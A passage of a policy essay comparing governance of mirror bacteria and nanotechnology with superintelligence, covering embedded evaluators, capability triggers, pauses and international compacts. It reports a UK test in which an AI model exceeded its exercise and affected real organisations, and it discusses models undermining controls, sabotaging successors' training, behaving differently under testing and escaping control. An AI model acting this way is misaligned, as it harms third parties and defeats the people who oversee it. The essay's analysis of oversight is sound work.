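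Zhu objects that people confuse mirror-image molecular biology with mirror life. Mirror proteins may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and he thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. He would prefer general guidelines covering all synthetic molecules and organisms that might endanger health. His objection to careless rules is fair, but the 38 authors had asked that no new restrictions be placed on making mirror proteins for medicine. The two sides actually disagree over a few steps between making those proteins and making a mirror cell.

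The blog essay *Mirror Life* makes the broader objection that biologists and campaigners feared disasters from recombinant DNA, genetically modified food and synthetic cells that never came. This is weak evidence about mirror life, mainly because none of those technologies reversed the molecules that immune systems have evolved to recognise. The essay is more useful as a reminder that precautions can remain in place after the fears that prompted them have faded.

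Others worry about who makes the rules. Cuéllar and colleagues note that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help someone make mirror bacteria. Zakaria found that scientists and officials often thought self-regulation would be enough, until RAND's researchers took them through scenarios such as a political crisis that led a country to seek a new biological weapon. Many then judged existing controls insufficient.

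The people raising the alarm also have interests. Participants in Geneva noted that public agencies paid for the early science, while philanthropists concerned with existential risk provided much of the money behind the warnings. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded Esvelt's early work and later helped fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the 38 authors co-founded. That fund supported the Washington workshop, requested another from the National Academies, and provides the secretariat for Carnegie's working group. These meetings are therefore less independent of one another than their number suggests, which makes their agreement less telling. The German review and the scientists who gave up their own projects are better evidence that the concern has substance.

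### Separating safe questions from enabling ones

Funders who want better evidence must avoid funding progress towards a mirror organism. An experiment fails the basic test if it needs, or would produce, anything that makes a mirror cell easier to build. For example, researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules that chemists already make, and learn something about immune evasion without advancing the technology. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of such questions, with grants to support the work.

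| Research | Reason for doing it | Position of people proposing limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror proteins and other molecules for drugs | They last longer in the body | Continue |
| Synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Basic biology | Mostly continue |
| Immune tests, antibiotic simulations, detection | To measure or reduce the danger | Encourage, in the open |
| Mirror ribosome | Cheaper production of mirror proteins | Disputed |
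| Complete mirror genome or full set of proteins | A step towards a mirror cell | Prevent |
| Mirror bacterium | Curiosity, or a factory for drugs | Prevent |

The ribosome, which Drexler took as his model for assemblers, is the hardest case. Zhu wants a mirror version because it could make mirror proteins more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop before building one, because she thinks it would then be fairly straightforward to make a living mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, but he could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into an organism. A funder can impose that condition on its own grantee but not on another laboratory that reads the published method, though a lack of tacit knowledge might slow that laboratory down.

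Funders can at least make these judgements before the work begins. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that they coordinate through an existing compact of biology funders and require a structured risk assessment with every grant application. That would work better than reviewing a finished paper, as American advisers had to do with bird flu research in 2011.

The results will need careful interpretation, because an immune cell's reaction to one mirror molecule would not show that a person could fight off a mirror infection. The 38 authors asked for "compelling evidence" of safety before anyone reconsiders the limits, and they will probably have to define it. Without an agreed threshold, people could cite any mildly reassuring experiment as a reason to relax the limits.

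### Why restraint came easily, and what nobody controls

The scientists gave up very little. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from Glass's institute, JCVI, says that its staff can think of no beneficial application and that chemists can already make any mirror molecules medicine needs. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria and no patients are waiting for one, whereas companies profit from each improvement in AI. Gene drive researchers could weigh the possibility of reducing malaria against the risks, and they continued their work.

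The field was also small enough that a few refusals could remove most of its support. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the day of the warning, calls it a minor and lightly funded branch of biology. The people best placed to build a mirror cell were among those asking others not to. When Adamala and Glass abandoned the goal, the field lost their expertise, and the critics could no longer be dismissed as not understanding the science. It is hard to tell how much the warning itself achieved, since the project was so difficult that it might have stalled anyway. But the change of direction is well documented, and several of the scientists involved attribute it directly to the arguments.

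The restraint has large gaps. A funder's pledge covers only its own money, and a government or a very rich donor could afford the sum that Cuéllar and colleagues mention. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now pursuing mirror bacteria, but they cannot inspect secret programmes. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may still try to make them because they reject the evidence, trust their own containment, or imagine they could control the bacteria as a weapon.

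Control over materials is also incomplete. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of the mirror-image components of DNA. But in mid-2026, the heads of major AI companies, DNA suppliers and security experts were still urging Congress to require screening even for orders of ordinary DNA.

Existing treaties also leave a gap. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents that have no peaceful justification. It would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but a scientist who built one out of curiosity could claim a peaceful purpose. One proposal from RAND's discussions is to use the convention to ban mirror cells for any purpose, but its member states would have to agree.

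## Applying the record to superintelligence

Unlike mirror bacteria, which almost nobody wanted, more capable AI is something many people want. Companies already sell the precursors of superintelligence and compete to improve them, so methods that worked for mirror life may fail for superintelligence. Other methods may work better than they did for assemblers, because researchers can already test these precursors.

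### How speculative superintelligence still is

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI has improved very quickly at problems whose answers are easy to check. In July 2025, the best score on an especially hard tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies.

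The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI.

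These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

AI is much weaker at inventing something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a test in which two models were asked to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people but may be able to soon. The main speculative question about superintelligence is now how soon AI will master this kind of open-ended work.

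### Four technologies compared

| | Assemblers | Nanomaterials | Mirror life | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated precursors | Carbon placed on silicon, a few atoms at a time | Already in products | Mirror proteins, but no cell | Models that solve very hard problems and speed up AI research |
| Private money | One company with a large team | Spread across many industries | Almost none | Very large and growing |
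| Benefits forgone by restraint | Perhaps vast, but none available soon | Many ordinary products | Very few | Very large, and some already arriving |
| Number of actors | A few teams | Thousands of firms | No known group | A few leading developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| Warning signs | A machine that reloads its tools | Animal tests | A complete mirror genome, if anyone published it | Frequent, but often confidential or hard to interpret |
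| Reversibility | Good for a sealed factory, poor for an escaped replicator | Fairly good; regulators can withdraw a product | Probably none after a release | Good for a model on a company's own computers; perhaps none for a superintelligence |
| Speeds its own development | Only after someone builds the first | No | No | Yes, already |

AI companies would give up far more by holding back than mirror biologists did. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold at the time of the estimate in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce the next model.

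AI is also unusual in that it contributes to its own progress. Carbon nanotubes don't help anyone make better nanotubes, and assemblers could speed their own development only after somebody had built one. AI models already do part of the work of developing AI, so the time available for governing them may shrink while governments are still discussing the rules.

There have been warning signs with AI, whereas RAND's researchers expected few before the first mirror organism. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a test in which it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment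 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes.

A policy of adjusting to evidence can therefore draw on the failures of today's AI models. But nobody knows whether a much more capable model would fail in similar ways, or whether there would still be time to respond after a serious failure.

### Feasibility reviews and forecasts

The American committee that studied assemblers in 2006 said which experiments would change its mind. That method suits AI, because researchers can test many of its abilities directly. A reviewer could record strong evidence that AI solves well-posed mathematical problems, moderate evidence from one company that it speeds up AI research, and no demonstration that it can run a whole research programme unaided.

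Much of the evidence is secret. Anyone could read Drexler's calculations in a book, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of the Royal Society's report had to trust its verdict on assemblers.

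Forecasters are better placed with AI than they were with nanotechnology, because questions about AI can be answered within months, which lets them learn from their many mistakes. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath's problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved 2 percent.

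Forecasts of what people will do with AI remain less reliable than forecasts of its capabilities, as the Boston laboratory trial showed. A government should therefore ask for separate forecasts of capabilities and effects, so that good predictions of test scores do not make predictions about the economy or weapons seem more reliable than they are.

### Assessors inside the companies

The social scientists who joined laboratories in the 2000s often had too little access, independence or authority. Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR is better on access and independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR's team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish.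 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its study of research speed, only free use of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements covering four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, agreed to a six-week pilot reviewing OpenAI's own tests.

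NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. The terms usefully allow Apollo to tell the public about the limits on its own work, a right that would have helped Viseu and her colleagues in nanotechnology.

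These arrangements also let assessors examine a model while the company is still using it internally. Evaluators used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that point is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. For example, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might interfere with the training of its successor.

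METR's October review shows both the value and the limits of such work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, working only from Anthropic's written report. The company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

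That is a frank judgement from people whose work the company could have suppressed. The reassurance it offers weakens each time Anthropic trains a more capable model.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company socially, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The complaint about independence is weaker than it looks, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, but the complaint about authority is correct. An embedded assessor can inform a decision to stop, but someone else must have the power to make it.

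### Early rules and the Manchester Compact

Early rules have worked best when the body enforcing them controlled something people needed. Developers of the most capable AI need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to track than ideas. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that international controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment. Dangerous AI that many people could afford would call for something closer to the governance of genetic engineering. Controls on chips could stop working if the cost of training falls, and their designers should plan for that.

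Most of the commitments made in 2026 are still voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei wants legislation that would go further and let the government block a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it.

It is important to cover internal use as well, because a rule about one setting can leave a technology unregulated elsewhere. In 1922 an American court refused to accept a lie-detector test as evidence, and judges largely kept the machines out of trials afterwards. But employers kept using them, and by 1983 were giving more than a million tests a year outside the federal government, according to the historical essay in Issues in Science and Technology. A law that covered only public releases of AI would similarly leave internal use unregulated.

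On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British law.

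The compact's central idea resembles the narrow red line that scientists have proposed for mirror bacteria, but it is harder to apply. Inspectors could recognise a mirror bacterium, but officials could argue for years about whether humans still control a system if they approve its work without fully understanding it. The compact will therefore need definitions and inspections as well as principles.

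A compact on superintelligence also has to look fair to countries that are behind. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to a work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). China would have a similar reason to reject a compact that preserved American companies' current lead.

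### What a delay buys

Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He still wants development to slow down. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

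The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said no incident had prompted the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, which makes up for much of the lost time.

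A waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research would do more, because it would apply again with every model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. By the project's estimates, continuing it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation would delay it by about two months.

Nobody can check these numbers directly, since only one version of history will happen. Lifland says the first number is probably a slight underestimate. The numbers are more useful for ranking the measures than for predicting a date.

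A company that pauses alone also can't delay the most advanced AI by more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it is two months ahead, stopping for six weeks can cause a delay of up to six weeks, but stopping for a year can cause a delay of only two months, because the rival then overtakes it. The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American slowdown could delay the most advanced AI by about that much at most, unless it also slowed China.

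Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. If so, they need an international agreement, and Lifland would pause AI research first to show China that the United States was serious. If a few months of better security and testing would be enough, Amodei's approach is more attractive. METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in the models of July 2026, which is some reason to doubt that a few months would be enough.

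AI developers resemble the gene drive researchers, whose work might help control malaria, more than the mirror biologists. Most AI developers will keep working, so restraint has to apply to particular steps, and somebody has to enforce it.

### Why capability should trigger reviews

British ministers planned to leave three years between their reviews of nanotechnology policy. That interval was sensible because toxicologists needed years to test a single kind of particle. It may be too long for AI, since the rise in AI scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier took 14 months.

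If reviews happen every 36 months and a 14-month rise like this one begins at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a review falls within it is 14/36, or about 39 percent. The average wait for the next review is 18 months, longer than the whole rise. An annual review would always fall within the rise, but on average six months after it began. At the rise's average speed, the best score climbs about 40 percentage points in six months.

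Shorter intervals help, but any fixed interval has a deeper problem when the pace can change. Let *r* be the pace of progress, measured so that *r* = 1 is the old pace, and let one unit be a month of progress at that pace. If reviews start every *T* months and take *d* months, the progress that can build up before reviewers report is

*r*(*T* + *d*)

Now suppose that reviewers start whenever capability has risen by *s* units. The most that can build up is

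*s* + *rd*

The table uses a one-month review and a trigger of six units.

| Rule | Old pace | Twice the pace | Four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 36 months | 37 | 74 | 148 |
| Review every 12 months | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| Review after six units of progress | 7 | 8 | 10 |

If the pace of progress doubles, unreviewed progress also doubles when reviews follow a calendar, but it hardly changes when a capability trigger starts them. Choosing the trigger requires knowing only how much new capability is acceptable without a review, whereas choosing an interval requires knowing the future pace, which AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. The review must still be quick, because a slow one makes *d* large, and unreviewed progress then depends heavily on the pace again.

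The calculation depends on measuring capability well, which is its weak point in practice. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier have reached 97.6 percent, leaving almost no room to measure further progress. A trigger based on that tier would never fire again. Progress can also jump, as it did when o3 went straight past 10 percent on FrontierMath, so a trigger set at that score would have given no advance notice. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

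Noisy measurements cause another problem, which Anthropic has already encountered. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version said the speed-up was plausibly greater than that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

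METR later estimated the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a company must act when research has doubled in speed, and the interval stays in the same proportion to the estimate. If the company waits until the whole interval is above 2, its best estimate will be about 2.5 when it acts. If it acts as soon as the top of the interval reaches 2, its best estimate will be about 1.4. Acting at the earlier point is clearly better for a mild response such as an outside review, because a false alarm would do little harm. A long halt might reasonably require more certainty.

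Kolt and colleagues observe that existing AI rules often allow for revision without specifying what information should lead to it. They think this flexibility can be useful, because nobody can list every possible surprise. That justifies letting officials order extra reviews, but it doesn't justify having no triggers at all. The only review based on time should be a check that the tests still work, done if no trigger has fired for about three months.

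### Lessons that others have drawn

Andrew Maynard, who advised a nanotechnology project in Washington, and his colleague Dudley draw a different lesson in an essay for The Conversation. They say nanotechnology succeeded because its developers involved people beyond the technical experts early on, including campaigners, social scientists and the public. They complain that the White House and the Senate have listened mainly to AI executives and engineers.

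Their explanation of the success is hard to confirm. Maynard helped carry out the engagement himself, and nanomaterials might have spread through industry without it. The largest American citizens' forum on nanotechnology influenced no known decision. But the advice is sound where outsiders know something that insiders do not, as immunologists did about mirror bacteria. AI companies may similarly know little about how hospitals or power grids fail, for example.

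Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, took six lessons for AI from the wider literature on emerging technologies:

- involve government, companies and civil society in a balanced and open way
- let the state do more than correct markets, for example by reducing harms and mediating between interests
- aim at social needs as well as economic growth
- use science diplomacy and international research to balance the talk of a race
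- draw on decades of work in computing ethics, and rely less on medical ethics
- adopt Responsible Innovation, which combines foresight, public involvement and reflection with a willingness to change course.

In 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018, Ulnicane and colleagues found enthusiasm for voluntary ethics codes but much more caution about regulation. They cite critics who suspect that companies promote such codes partly to delay binding rules. The same suspicion could apply to the voluntary pledges of 2026.

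These lessons mostly concern who should take part and what they should aim for. They are little help in deciding how to stop a company that disagrees or when to act. Timing matters for superintelligence because even a balanced committee would achieve little if it met too late.

### Resilience or prevention

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the results of Epoch's experiment.

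Resilience has a practical advantage over prevention because it works no matter who builds the dangerous system. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI agent. The money is well spent even if superintelligence never arrives, so resilience is easy to justify on limited evidence.

Learning from harms after they occur works only if people can recover from them. If a superintelligence permanently escaped human control, society could not learn from the experience and do better next time.

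The disagreement depends largely on whether slow institutions would also slow AI research. Hospitals and government departments take years to change how they work, but an AI company can give its own researchers a new model at once. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. So Kapoor and his colleagues may well be right about the pace of AI's effects on most of the economy but not worried enough about what happens inside a few companies. Governments can fund resilience across society and reserve prevention for the few steps that people might be unable to reverse, such as letting AI build its successor unaided.

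### Whether the analogies mislead

Some people think older technologies have nothing to teach about AI. Ulnicane and colleagues quote a European Parliament document which claimed that AI would divide past and future societies so sharply that even the internet was no starting point for reflection. Hatz lists critics' more specific objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses everywhere, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work on AI, and experts disagree about its risks.

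Hatz replies that an analogy can help even when two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, show which policies are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. The first two functions are valuable. One study in the review points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime atomic bomb project. It concludes that a leading AI company should not put off its safety work until just before it succeeds, because rivals would be close behind. That conclusion depends only on secrets leaking, so it doesn't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons in other ways.

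The third function is riskier because a famous precedent can make a bad proposal look respectable as easily as a good one. People also tend to choose the precedent that suits them, such as the internet if they want light regulation or nuclear weapons if they want strict controls.

Whether a past policy is a good model for AI depends on what made it work and whether that condition holds for AI. Voluntary restraint worked for mirror life because scientists gave up little, but AI developers would have to give up much more. AI developers, like nuclear engineers, have small failures to study, but people might not survive a large AI failure. Experience with recombinant DNA turned out to be reassuring, but nobody can promise that experience with AI will be.

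This test rules out many easy comparisons, but not those that fail for a reason nobody has thought of. No earlier technology in the table was already helping to design its successor, so lessons about the speed of events deserve the least trust. Lessons about secrecy, incentives and enforcement should carry over better because they depend on human behaviour.

### A procedure, with signs of failure

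1. Divide "superintelligence" into separate abilities and record the evidence for each. This has failed if officials treat a high score in mathematics as proof that AI can run a laboratory, or treat one failed experiment as proof that it never will.
2. Forecast each ability and its effects separately, with dates and probabilities. If the results keep falling outside the forecasters' ranges on the same side, governments should stop relying on those ranges.
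3. Set capability triggers well below the level that would be dangerous, and write down the response to each in advance. The warning sign is a developer that reaches a trigger and then starts to debate what it meant. Another is a test close to its maximum score with no replacement ready.
4. Place independent assessors inside each leading company before it begins to train a new model. They are failing as a check if the company keeps redacting most of the important evidence, or if nobody can name a decision that their findings changed.
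5. Give a public authority the power to delay training, internal use and release. As long as every delay is one that a company chose for itself, this step is incomplete.
6. Negotiate the same limits with rival countries, along with inspections they can accept. Trouble is likely if the countries that are behind see the terms as protecting the leader, or if a developer that obeys the limits is losing ground to one that doesn't.
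7. Strengthen the defences that would help whoever builds the system, such as backups for hospitals and screening of DNA orders. These are inadequate if exercises and real incidents keep exposing the same weaknesses.
8. State which results would loosen or tighten the rules, and pay for the research that could produce them. If nobody can name such a result, the rules will probably change only after a lobbying campaign or a disaster.
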